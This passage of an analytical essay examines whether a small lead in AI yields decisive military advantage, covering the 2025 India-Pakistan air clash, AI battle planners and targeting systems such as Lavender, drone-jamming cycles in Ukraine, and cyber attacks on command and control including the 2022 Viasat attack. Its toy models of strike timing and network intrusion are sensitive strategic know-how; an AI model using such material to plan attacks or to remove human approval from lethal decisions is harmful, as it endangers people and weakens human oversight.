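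Missile range seems to have mattered most, because India had misjudged it. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) reports that Indian pilots thought the PL-15 could reach only about 150 kilometres and believed they were out of range. Pakistani officials say the missile that hit the Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away, and Indian officials say it came from even farther. If India had known the true range, it could have kept its jets farther back or planned a different attack.

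The data link made the ambush possible. A Swedish-made surveillance plane passed its radar picture to the J-10Cs. Experts say this allowed them to keep their own radars off and approach undetected. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* says the Rafale's pilot had less than a minute's warning. India was still trying to build a similar network, which was harder because it buys aircraft from so many countries. Pakistani officials also credit jamming. Indian officials deny that jamming blinded the Rafales but admit that it appears to have disrupted the Sukhoi.

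There is little evidence that better pilots decided the result. Orders may have mattered more. India's defence attaché in Jakarta said his country lost aircraft only because its political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences. Such an order would have let Pakistani radars and launch aircraft work undisturbed, though the claim also sounds like an excuse. The case supports the view that a modest advantage in information can produce a one-sided fight. It also shows that such an advantage can fade quickly once the enemy knows about it.

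### Winning in the air and losing the war

India stopped flying crewed aircraft for two days and changed its tactics. On 10 May it said it had struck at least nine air bases and radar sites. Officials on both sides say India's BrahMos cruise missiles repeatedly got through Pakistan's defences. India also hit a Pakistani surveillance plane in its hangar. A Swiss study summarised by The Wire concludes that Pakistan won the first night decisively, but that India later gained clear air superiority.

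A losing air force can also refuse to fight. Iraqi pilots began fleeing to Iran within days of the war's start in 1991. This limited how many aircraft the coalition could shoot down, but gave the coalition control of the sky. A stronger country in Iraq's position might have kept its aircraft in shelters and attacked coalition airfields with missiles.

Control of the sky doesn't determine the outcome on the ground either. Israel's air victory over the Bekaa Valley was almost perfect, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) describes the invasion it supported as a prolonged conflict with mixed results. The US Navy achieved its 12-to-1 kill ratio in the last year of major American combat in Vietnam, but North Vietnam won the war two years later.

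## Faster decisions and deeper planning

Pakistan's J-10C pilots succeeded in May 2025 because they fired before Indian pilots knew they were in range. Better AI might give a whole headquarters a similar advantage by letting it find targets, make plans and issue orders before the enemy can respond.

Military writers usually explain the advantage of faster decisions with John Boyd's decision cycle, which describes combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means working out what the observations mean, and Boyd thought it was the most important step. A pilot who completes the loop faster changes the situation while the opponent is still reacting to the old one, so the opponent's decisions fit the situation less and less.

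A fast decision can still be a bad one. For example, a headquarters that orders a strike within ten seconds still wastes the missile if the target is a decoy. Speed matters most when targets soon move away, while the quality of the decision matters most when weapons are scarce. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, Pfaff (2026) argues that the advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, which takes good judgement as well as speed.

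### A three-minute difference

Suppose mobile missile launchers stop, fire and drive away 25 minutes after stopping. Each side needs 5 minutes to detect an enemy launcher, and its missile takes 10 minutes to arrive, which leaves 10 minutes for the decision. Blue decides in 9 minutes, so its missiles land after 24 minutes and hit every launcher. Red needs 12 minutes to decide, so its missiles always land two minutes after the launchers have left. If the launchers left after 20 minutes, both sides would always miss, and if they stayed for 30, both would always hit.

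Real crews don't leave on such an exact schedule. If they leave after 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of one minute, Blue hits 84 percent of launchers and Red hits 2 percent. With a standard deviation of five minutes, Blue hits 58 percent and Red hits 34 percent. Crews can therefore remove much of a faster enemy's advantage by leaving at irregular times.

### Experiments with AI planners

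In *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), two US Army researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo plan a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The model produced plans within seconds, and a commander could revise and approve one within a few minutes. Goecks and Waytowich report that the model produced sound plans faster than a human expert or older AI methods did.

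The test was easy in some important ways. The model received a list of every enemy unit and its position. Most enemy units moved to fixed defensive positions and waited. Each friendly unit also followed its first order until the battle ended, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the model would adapt to surprises.

The US Air Force has run more realistic trials since 2025, in a series it calls the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons. The first trial made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Later trials had these results:

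| Trial | Task | People without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choosing weapons for targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Planning a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| Combined trial, May 2026 | Identifying objects, choosing forces and planning | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

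Officials described the quality of the DASH 2 plans differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the plans wouldn't have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without allowing for the weather. Both accounts could be right, since people make mistakes too. One change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Small differences in software can evidently matter a lot, but a rival could probably make such a change quickly.

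The DASH 3 figures from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) overstate the AI's advantage. The Air Force gave the participants unfamiliar problems involving several services and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up all the data beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The trial covered only one of the 13 steps needed to produce an executable plan. A plan counted as "viable" if it could work given limits such as fuel and available forces, which is a much easier test than whether it would beat an enemy who reacts.

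The figures for May 2026 come from one captain's account of his team's work, reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). The trial was still an advance because tools from different companies passed data to one another and handled three steps in a row. The Air Force held another trial later in the summer. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force designed the series so that successful tools can move to classified networks.

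Together, the trials are good evidence that AI can speed up planning enormously. But they compare AI with people working unaided, which is a much bigger gap than the one between models a few months apart. The best tool in DASH 3 may have won because its developers prepared the data well, and a country with slightly older models could do that too.

### AI targeting in real wars

The public evidence from wars mostly covers how many targets AI can produce and how few people it needs. Pfaff reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to direct its artillery and air strikes with 20 people, a job that had required far more during the Iraq War. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options within seconds, but people still choose the targets.

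The most detailed account of AI targeting in combat comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, although the army knew that roughly 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. At those rates, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would be mistakes. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. Even if the officers are right, Israel was already far stronger than Hamas, so the case is weak evidence about a war between equals.

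### Traps that only a deeper planner can see

AI could also improve plans by looking further ahead. Pruet and colleagues define a planner's horizon as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge the consequences. A trap is a move that seems good until the planner looks far enough ahead. If one side's horizon is long enough to reveal a trap and its rival's is slightly too short, the first side can set traps the rival can't avoid.

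For example, Blue might leave a bridge weakly defended:

1. Red captures the bridge.
2. Blue retreats without a fight.
3. Red sends a tank brigade across.
4. Blue destroys the bridge with missiles.
5. Red's tanks run out of fuel, and Blue surrounds them.

A Red planner that looks three moves ahead sees a successful crossing. At four moves it sees a broken bridge, which may seem an acceptable loss. The plan looks disastrous only at five moves. If Blue can see five moves ahead and Red only four, Blue can set this trap and Red will probably fall into it. The trap fails if both can see six moves ahead, because Red stays away, or if both can see only three, because Blue doesn't think of it.

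A planner that checks ten options at every move needs ten times as much computing power to look one move further ahead. America's sevenfold advantage in AI computing power would therefore add less than one move, or nearly two if there were only three options at each move. Software that discards bad options early can look much further with the same computing power, so a lead in methods could matter more than a lead in chips. But even a large lead in resources may bring only a small lead in depth, which is decisive only if the war includes traps that the stronger side can plan far enough ahead to see and the weaker side can't.

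Pruet and colleagues support their argument with a paper on how language models search through options and one on how people reason about each other in games. Neither tests planning depth in war, where both sides hide things and luck matters. If Blue has hidden its missiles, Red could look 20 moves ahead and still not see the trap. Red would need better intelligence, or a cautious rule such as never sending a whole brigade over a single bridge. Red may also have brought a portable bridge that Blue doesn't know about, in which case Blue has given up its own bridge for nothing.

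Chance makes long traps unreliable. If each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of going as Blue expects, the trap works 59 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, that falls to 17 percent. Suppose Blue gains 100 points if the trap works and loses 30 if it fails, because it has lost the bridge. Blue then needs at least a 23 percent chance of success to break even, so the trap is well worth setting when each step is 90 percent predictable, but a mistake at 70 percent.

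AI can still outplay people when there is luck and hidden information. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker. But the match lasted 120,000 hands, enough for most of the luck to even out, whereas a general may fight only a few major battles. And a failed plan may have been the best one available, as Pfaff points out, so commanders could struggle to tell which side has the better planner.

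*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models planned for 136 situations taken from conflicts since 1945. The models made much worse decisions when they lacked information or had been compressed to run on small computers, which units at the front might have to use. Small models broke the laws of war in nearly 70 percent of the legal tests. Closed models consistently beat open ones, which did especially badly in difficult terrain or when one side was much stronger.

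This somewhat supports the idea that a modest lead in models grows under difficult conditions. However, the study dates from March 2026, and today's best open models are about as good on general tests as September's closed models, so some of the weaknesses may be gone. Other tests leave out uncertainty altogether. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which measures the legal risks of AI planning, states that it did not simulate random events or unreliable information.

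### The slowest step

Speeding up planning helps less as planning becomes a smaller share of the total time. Suppose the decision step in the launcher example falls from 19 minutes to one, as planning did in DASH 3. The missile then lands after 16 minutes instead of 34. The whole process is only about twice as fast, even though planning is 19 times as fast, because detection and flight still take 15 minutes.

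The difference between two countries that both use AI would be smaller still. If Blue's AI needs 20 seconds and Red's needs a minute, Blue's missiles land 40 seconds sooner. Even if launchers left after 16 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, Blue would hit 55 percent of them and Red 50 percent. Red could make up the difference by placing its missiles slightly closer to the front.

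Checking can also become the slowest step. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour. Checking one tool's solutions at a minute each would take a person 100 hours. If 70 percent were valid, about 1,800 would be wrong. A commander needs only one good plan for each problem, but software that ranks the plans can overlook the same things as the software that wrote them.

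A quick, feasible plan can also pursue the wrong goal. Gallitelli (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that the United States measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated their counts, and only 2 percent of American commanders later called the measure effective. The COA-GPT experiment awarded ten points for every enemy unit destroyed. An army that judged its AI in a similar way could repeat the Vietnam mistake much faster.

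Some mistakes happen too fast to correct. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing all three men on board. If two automated forces faced each other, either could treat the other's mistaken shot as an attack and respond before anyone understood what had happened. The danger would be greatest if either country planned to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation in Chinese military writing on AI.

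### Headquarters and the front line

Burdette and colleagues compare centralised command with mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. They expect mission command to survive, and advise the US military to use AI to support it. A headquarters with excellent AI still has reason to delegate, even if it might be tempted to control every unit directly, because units at the front know things it doesn't. A battalion commander may know that a bridge is cracked, or that the crews haven't slept for two days, and neither fact may be in any database.

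Delegation is also a simple way to speed up decisions. If Red spends 4 of its 12 minutes asking headquarters for permission to fire, it can let the battery commander decide and cut its time to 8 minutes. Red would then be faster than Blue without improving its AI.

Central control also depends on radio links and command posts that the enemy will attack. Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* says this danger is partly why the US Navy and Air Force adopted mission command. In Ukraine, Russia has lost one general after another to precision strikes on headquarters, according to Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024). AI could help by making headquarters smaller and easier to disperse. But Richards and Arrington warn that a small staff has fewer people to take over when the network fails or a senior officer is killed.

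China faces a harder choice about whether to delegate. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers want more delegation, but China's leaders prefer central political control. AI might seem to let them decide faster without delegating, at least while their communications work. RAND warns that if they did delegate, Chinese forces could behave more aggressively and with less coordination in a crisis.

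### Removing the human

The usual reply to these objections is that AI will eventually take over the slow human steps. Scharre's *Hyperwar* describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, when machines fight too fast for people to keep up. Lacey (2026) expects in *Humanity's Last Order* that AGI will make the commander's intent decisive at that point. People would set goals and limits before the fighting and leave the decisions during it to machines. That would remove a delay, but people can't write instructions in advance for every surprise.

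Chinese officers have described something similar. Major General Zeng Haiqing writes that intelligent combat systems can shorten Boyd's loop and make "instant kills" possible. Two authors from an air defence brigade propose that software should issue a live list of targets and assign the best available weapon to each, as a taxi app assigns drivers. Wang and colleagues think that current AI is well suited to finding and identifying targets, but that many tactical decisions need a better understanding of the world than models had in late 2025. They warn that relying on brittle systems to approve attacks would give the enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

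Automation could make a small lead matter much more. Suppose the launchers leave after 20 minutes, AI planning takes one minute and human approval takes six. The missile lands after 22 minutes and misses, but without the approval step it would land after 16 and hit. If both governments required an error rate below 1 percent before removing human approval, a country whose AI erred in 0.9 percent of cases could automate, while a rival at 1.1 percent could not. But the rival sets its own limit, so it could decide just as fast as the leader by accepting slightly more mistakes, and faster if the leader kept human approval.

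## Faster cycles of weapon and countermeasure

AI could also speed up a slower contest, in which engineers change a weapon and the enemy's engineers look for a countermeasure. The adaptation cycle is the time a side needs to counter an enemy weapon feature or to field a new one of its own, which can be as small as a new radio frequency. If AI shortened one side's cycle enough, the other side might never catch up with the latest change, which would satisfy the fourth premise.

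### A simple model

Suppose Blue fields a new drone feature every 12 weeks and Red needs 6 weeks to counter each one. Blue then has an unanswered feature half the time. If AI lets Blue field a feature every 6 weeks, Blue always has one, because each new feature arrives just as Red counters the last. If Red also uses AI and halves its response time to 3 weeks, Blue again has an unanswered feature only half the time.

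The share of the time that Blue has an unanswered feature is Red's response time divided by the interval between Blue's new features, up to a maximum of 100 percent. A small edge therefore has a fairly small effect. If both sides start out taking 12 weeks to produce a new feature and 6 weeks to answer one, and Blue becomes 10 percent faster at both, Blue has an unanswered feature 55 percent of the time and Red has one 45 percent of the time. The ratio is 1.21 to 1, a steepness *k* of only 2 in the toy formula. Irregular timing lowers Blue's share. If Red takes 6 weeks to respond and Blue's features arrive at random, once every 6 weeks on average, Blue has an unanswered one only 63 percent of the time instead of 100 percent, because some arrive close together and leave gaps elsewhere.

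A change in Blue's speed has a larger effect if Red can work on only one countermeasure at a time. If Blue fields a feature every 7 weeks, Red counters each one before the next appears. If Blue fields one every 5 weeks, Red falls steadily behind, and after two years it has countered 16 of Blue's 20 features. Red can avoid this backlog by setting up a second team or by ignoring features that Blue has stopped using.

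### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how these cycles work. In spring 2022 Ukrainian troops used small commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) describes how Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, which drown out the radio signal between pilot and drone. The Ukrainians then added signal amplifiers and separate antennas. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through the drone's camera, appeared in early 2023. That year jammers shrank from several tons to as little as one kilogram, so individual soldiers could carry them.

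Drone makers also changed frequencies. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there weren't enough jammers at the front to cover them all. This favours the drone, since its pilot needs only one frequency that the defender hasn't jammed.

In spring 2024 Ukraine began using two new programs, MILELRS and MILBETA, on the cheap civilian electronics its drones already carried. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) explains that the programs encrypted the control signal and switched channels automatically. Russian jammers stopped bringing down large numbers of drones, so Russia began jamming the video signal instead. Ukrainian engineers have only partly solved that problem.

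A Russian developer saw in 2023 that control signals needed encryption and built a system called Kuznechik. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, Russia's procurement authorities at first derided it. Russia was slow here because officials ignored an invention it already had, so better AI for its engineers wouldn't have helped much.

Some countermeasures need no engineering. One Ukrainian told Molloy that a Russian jammer called Shtora works for 15 seconds and then pauses, and that pilots have learned to use the pauses.

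Fibre-optic drones can't be jammed because the pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind the drone. A Ukrainian company built one in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian fibre-optic drones, and by Molloy's account Ukrainians replicated them a week later, though Ukrainian engineers had a two-year head start on the design. Mass production took much longer. Russia increased its output from November 2024, while Ukraine struggled to do the same.

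More than two years after Beskrestnov's report, nobody can jam fibre-optic drones. Soldiers stop them with nets and shotguns, and other drones sometimes cut the cable. In the wooded parts of Kursk, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from snagging, which gave soldiers time to shoot. A weapon that the enemy can't jam evidently need not be decisive, especially if the enemy soon has it too. Molloy's interviewees still use radio-controlled drones, and both sides still jam them, so Kostiuk and colleagues go too far when they say fibre-optic drones made the jamming contest obsolete.

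Onboard target recognition is another way around jamming. Software in the drone locks on to the target and steers the last part of the flight, even if the pilot loses contact. Kostiuk and colleagues report that drones with even simple aiming software hit moving vehicles and dug-in positions more often than drones steered by hand. The software has to run on a small computer, so a lead in very large models may not help much. Russia's Lancet attack drone uses smuggled Nvidia modules for target recognition, according to Ruzic.

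Interceptor drones took longer to develop. When a Ukrainian instructor proposed hunting drones with other drones in 2023, soldiers thought it was impossible. In February 2024, a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone for the first time. By 2026, according to one Ukrainian brigade, interceptors accounted for a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine. Besides the drones, crews needed radar to find targets in the dark and training to work with the radar operators. An interceptor fast enough to catch a long-range Shahed attack drone also can't hit a slow reconnaissance drone.

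Neither side has turned a temporary lead in this contest into victory. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes a war now defined less by territorial gains than by technological competition.

### How long a cycle takes

Published estimates of the cycle's length in Ukraine range from a week to six months. Molloy held semi-structured interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian fighters and drone makers as well as Australian officials and experts. Schwennesen and colleagues visited Ukrainian workshops and front-line units. *Closing the Loop* (Olsen, Hillion and Smith, 2026), a study of an American airborne brigade, mentions Ukraine's cycle. CEPA, a think tank, quotes the drone expert Samuel Bendett.

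| What changes | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Designs at Ukrainian drone companies | One week | A manufacturer's reply to a critic, quoted by Schwennesen and colleagues |
| Ukrainian innovations in general | 2 to 4 weeks | Olsen and colleagues |
| New drones and defences on both sides | 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett's survey of the technology |
| Major features of Ukrainian long-range drones | 4 to 6 weeks | Molloy |
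| Ukrainian designs, from feedback to improvement | 6 months on average | Schwennesen and colleagues |

These are mostly judgements by people close to the war rather than measurements of how long a sample of changes took. The manufacturer also had a reason to emphasize its speed, because the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall had just compared Ukrainian drone-making to playing with Legos.

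The estimates are compatible if small changes take days or weeks and important ones take months. Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of front-line drones from spring 2022 to the end of 2025 into eight phases, or about one every five or six months, though a different analyst might count five or twelve. But a country planning to win by adapting faster than its enemy should probably think in terms of the longer cycle, since a weekly software update seldom changes how armies fight.

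### What AI can speed up

AI could help with most of the desk work in a cycle. It could compare thousands of flight recordings and find that drones are failing on one frequency. It could suggest a different antenna, write code for a new way of switching channels, and test the design against simulated jammers. It could also pick the most useful test flights and analyse the results. But people still have to record the enemy's signals, fly the tests, make the parts and train the crews.

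Here is an invented schedule for countering a new jammer, with AI that does the desk work ten times as fast:

| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Record signals and recover wreckage | 1 | 1 |
| Work out what the enemy changed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Design a response and write the code | 3 | 0.3 |
| Try it in simulation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fly test drones | 1 | 1 |
| Make and deliver new parts | 4 | 4 |
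| Train crews | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7.5** |

AI saves 4.5 weeks. A rival whose AI is half as fast, speeding up the desk work five times, needs 8 weeks in total, so doubling the AI's speed saves half a week. That half week matters more for a change that needs only new software, which takes 3.5 weeks with the faster AI and 4 weeks with the slower one. If each side took that same time to field a feature and to counter one, the leader would always have an unanswered feature, but the rival would have one 88 percent of the time.

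Skipping the test flights would save another week but would be risky, because a simulation can only include jammers the engineers know about. The Sparrow missile's failures over Vietnam are a warning against unrealistic tests. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* says most Ukrainian drone developers send technicians to the front to gather information and make upgrades. One founder says even in Ukraine you have to be close to the front to keep up.

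Olsen and colleagues estimate that approvals take up 60 percent of the time between the US Army's decision to buy a small drone and its deployment. Even if AI eliminated the rest of that time, soldiers would still wait 60 percent as long as they do now. Halving the approval time would shorten the wait by 30 percent without any AI.

The field studies contain little direct evidence that AI has shortened the cycle in Ukraine. Schwennesen and colleagues found that operators and technicians increasingly ask AI language tools for help configuring equipment and connecting parts. This probably saves time at the front, but it is a much smaller role than designing the weapons.

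### One-time and compounding gains

In the schedule above, AI shortens the cycle once, from 12 weeks to 7.5, and the rival can later get the same gain by adopting similar tools. The leader's advantage would compound if these tools also helped engineers build better ones.

Suppose each cycle improves the tools enough to cut the next cycle's desk work by 20 percent. After ten cycles, the desk work falls from 5 weeks to about half a week. But the physical steps still take 7 weeks, so the full cycle, which starts at 12 weeks, can never become twice as fast. If every step instead took 20 percent less time each cycle, the full cycle would shrink to nine days after ten rounds, which would take about a year. A small head start could then grow very large, because the leader would complete many cycles while the rival was still finishing one.

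For that to happen, factories, deliveries, flight tests and training would all have to keep getting faster. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might speed up some of these steps, but nothing in the Ukrainian evidence resembles them. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones show how hard it can be to speed up the physical steps. One drone maker told Molloy that fibre production had to grow from zero in 2024 and 2025, and that making unbroken strands 30 to 50 kilometres long requires a capable production line.

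AI might instead make each new feature a bigger improvement, even if features arrived no more often. The model above counts all features equally, so a breakthrough worth fifty ordinary upgrades would count as one feature. Aschenbrenner's case depends on breakthroughs of that size. So far, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, AI in this war has mainly helped people process data, find targets and navigate.

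### Copying, capture and exposure

Copying often takes less effort than inventing, because the copier knows the idea works and can skip the failed attempts. If Blue takes 12 weeks to invent each feature and Red takes 3 weeks to copy it, Blue has its newest feature to itself a quarter of the time. A copy removes the inventor's relative advantage, but it isn't a countermeasure, as fibre-optic drones show.

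Kostiuk and colleagues expect tactical superiority to go to whichever side first uses AI in drones on a massive scale. Being first may not be enough, though, because a follower with more factories can gain more from an invention than the inventor does. In their own account, Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones first, and Russia then mass-produced them.

Captured weapons make copying easier. Russia recovered the code of Ukraine's MILELRS and MILBETA programs and has worked hard to understand and use it. Russian technical intelligence also examined captured Bumblebee drones, praised their components and warned that the technology would prove effective, according to Ruzic. A crashed drone can contain the finished recognition software, but not the data and tools engineers used to make it. Capture therefore helps the enemy copy current features more than develop new ones, so a leader whose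 tools kept improving would lose less from it.

Countries that aren't fighting can also learn from a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge and that AI capabilities tested in battle are spreading. China could therefore be familiar with an American AI capability used in one war before the next war begins.

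Using a weapon reveals it to the enemy, but a slow organisation can fail to counter it long after its engineers know what to do. In March 2026, during the American-Israeli campaign against Iran, an attack destroyed an American E-3 radar plane parked in the open at a Saudi air base about 700 kilometres from Iran. The Lowy Institute's *Modern War and the Systemic Learning Deficit in Western Military Institutions* points out that the US Air Force had had years of warning about this kind of threat.

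### Holding a weapon back

If using a weapon prompts the enemy to start work on a countermeasure, the leading state may do better to wait before using it. Admiral Jackie Fisher, who led the Royal Navy when it built HMS *Dreadnought*, called a rough version of this idea "plunging". Blanken and Lepore (2011) turned it into a formal model in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*. In their model, each state can introduce new technology, match its rivals' level or withdraw from the competition, and it doesn't have to use the best technology it can build. Blanken and Lepore find that a state with a large lead should sometimes withhold a new technology and release it only to outdo a rival's efforts.

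Suppose a rival can match any new battleship three years after seeing it. If the leader builds its new ship immediately, it uses up its three-year lead while the rival's fleet is still weak, and makes its own older ships obsolete. If it waits until the rival has nearly finished a fleet of the older type, the rival has wasted its money, and the three-year lead begins when the leader most needs it. *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (Blanken, 2017) argues that the United States could help prevent the rise of dangerous rivals by slowing its own research and development.

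A country could also save up new features in peacetime. In the first example, Blue fields four features in 48 weeks and has one unanswered feature for half of that time. If Blue keeps all four secret and introduces them together at the start of a war, Red faces four unanswered features for at least six weeks. A modest research lead could then give Blue a large advantage in the opening campaign, though Blue would have to win before Red caught up.

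But stored features go out of date. If each has a 10 percent chance per month of becoming useless, perhaps because Red changes its equipment, only 28 percent of those kept for a year will still work. Blue also can't test them in combat without revealing them. Blanken and Lepore's result is about states with large leads, but a country whose AI is only a few months ahead has to worry that its rival will soon have the same idea and use it first.

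A secret weapon can't deter anyone. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a model of crisis bargaining from the Futures Lab at CSIS, an American think tank, in which a state may reveal a new capability instead of applying direct military pressure. The rival then revises its estimate of the balance of power and is more likely to back down. If the rival doesn't back down, its engineers can start work on a countermeasure before war begins.

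## Cyber attack on command and control at the start of a war

A country has even more reason to hold back a cyber attack than a battleship, because a defender who finds the way in can sometimes close it on every machine within days. A country that has secretly entered its rival's networks therefore has good reason to save the attack for the start of a war. The best target at that point is command and control, which consists of the people, networks and procedures through which commanders direct forces.

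The benefit could be very large. In the missile-salvo example, a fleet that fired first sank ten identical ships and lost none. A cyber attack that delayed the enemy's missiles by one salvo would have the same result, even if the attacker had no advantage in ships, missiles or interceptors.

### From a flaw to a lasting effect

Suppose Blue wants to blind Red's air-defence radars on the first night of a war. It first has to find a flaw in Red's network, such as a programming mistake or a wrong setting, and use it to get in and stay there unnoticed. It then has to blind the radars, which requires knowing how Red's radars, data links and missile batteries depend on one another. Finally, it has to keep the radars blind until its bombers have left, while Red's technicians try to restore them.

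If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole attack works 41 percent of the time. An AI that raised the chance of finding a flaw to 99 percent would increase the whole attack's chance of success to only 51 percent.

The later steps also take time. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral interviewed in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, says it takes months to work out what a system does and whether the attacker has access to it. Attackers usually do this work in peacetime.

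### How long a flaw stays usable

As an article in War on the Rocks points out, whether AI's skill at finding flaws helps attackers or defenders depends on how fast each side can exploit or patch them. A simple model shows what a lead adds. Once Blue finds a flaw in Red's software, it can use it until Red has found and fixed the same flaw:

Window = Red's delay in finding the flaw + the time Red needs to fix it

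If Red's AI is six months behind Blue's and nobody else finds the flaw, Red will find it about six months after Blue does. If Red then needs a month to update its machines, the window is seven months. Blue has to spend part of that time gaining access and preparing the attack. If this takes four months, Blue has three months left to strike.

| Situation | Red's delay | Time to fix | Window | Time left to strike |
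|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 3 months |
| Six-month lead, Red patches in a week | 6 months | 0.25 months | 6.25 months | 2.25 months |
| Three-month lead | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | none |
| Six-month lead, but Red gets an equally good model after a month | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | none |
| Six-month lead, old equipment | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | 26 months |
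| No lead, old equipment | 0 months | 24 months | 24 months | 20 months |

Access to a better model helps Red much more than faster patching, which hardly helps while Red doesn't know about the flaw. Blue's lead matters most against a modern, well-maintained network, where it accounts for nearly all the time Blue has to strike. Against old equipment, Blue would have 20 months to strike even with no lead.

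The time left to strike also depends heavily on how long Blue needs to prepare. If AI cut preparation from four months to one, a six-month lead would give Blue six months to strike instead of three, and a three-month lead would give it three months instead of none.

Red doesn't have to build the better model itself, since it may be able to download a comparable one within months, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Also, if a company with early access to such a model fixes a program that armed forces everywhere use, Red can install the fix too. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes a coalition of companies to help secure free and open-source software, which would close many windows of vulnerability.

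When Blue's own forces use the same program, Blue must choose between reporting the flaw, which protects its networks but gives up the attack, and keeping it secret, which leaves those networks open to anyone else who finds it. Software that only Red's military uses avoids this problem, but Blue may find it harder to get a copy to study.

### The pressure to strike first

Secret access to networks tends to be lost over time. Suppose Blue is inside three Red networks and needs all three for its attack, and each month Red has a 10 percent chance of discovering each intrusion. Blue has a 73 percent chance of still having all three after one month, and a 15 percent chance after six months. A government that expects war anyway might prefer to start it while the attack still works.

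The pressure is weaker if Blue's AI can find new ways in as fast as Red closes the old ones. A country with a secure lead can also wait. The end of a lead may be more dangerous than its beginning, because a country whose rival is about to get an equally good model might decide that it has to act before it loses its advantage.

Blue also has reasons to keep its access secret and not attack at all. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a large cyber attack can expose the flaws that made it possible, and that the same access might be more useful for spying. Countries do prepare access in peacetime. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration. The Americans found out, which shows how hard it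 can be to keep such access secret until a war.

The secrecy is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. Blue can't easily correct Red's mistake, because proving that it has access would tell Red what to look for.

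### The Viasat attack of 2022

Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat is the best-documented attempt to cut a country's communications at the start of a war. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), hostile traffic began flooding part of its European network at 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022. Intruders had also used a misconfigured device to reach the system that manages customers' modems, and they sent many modems commands that stopped them from connecting. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, including most of those active in Ukraine.

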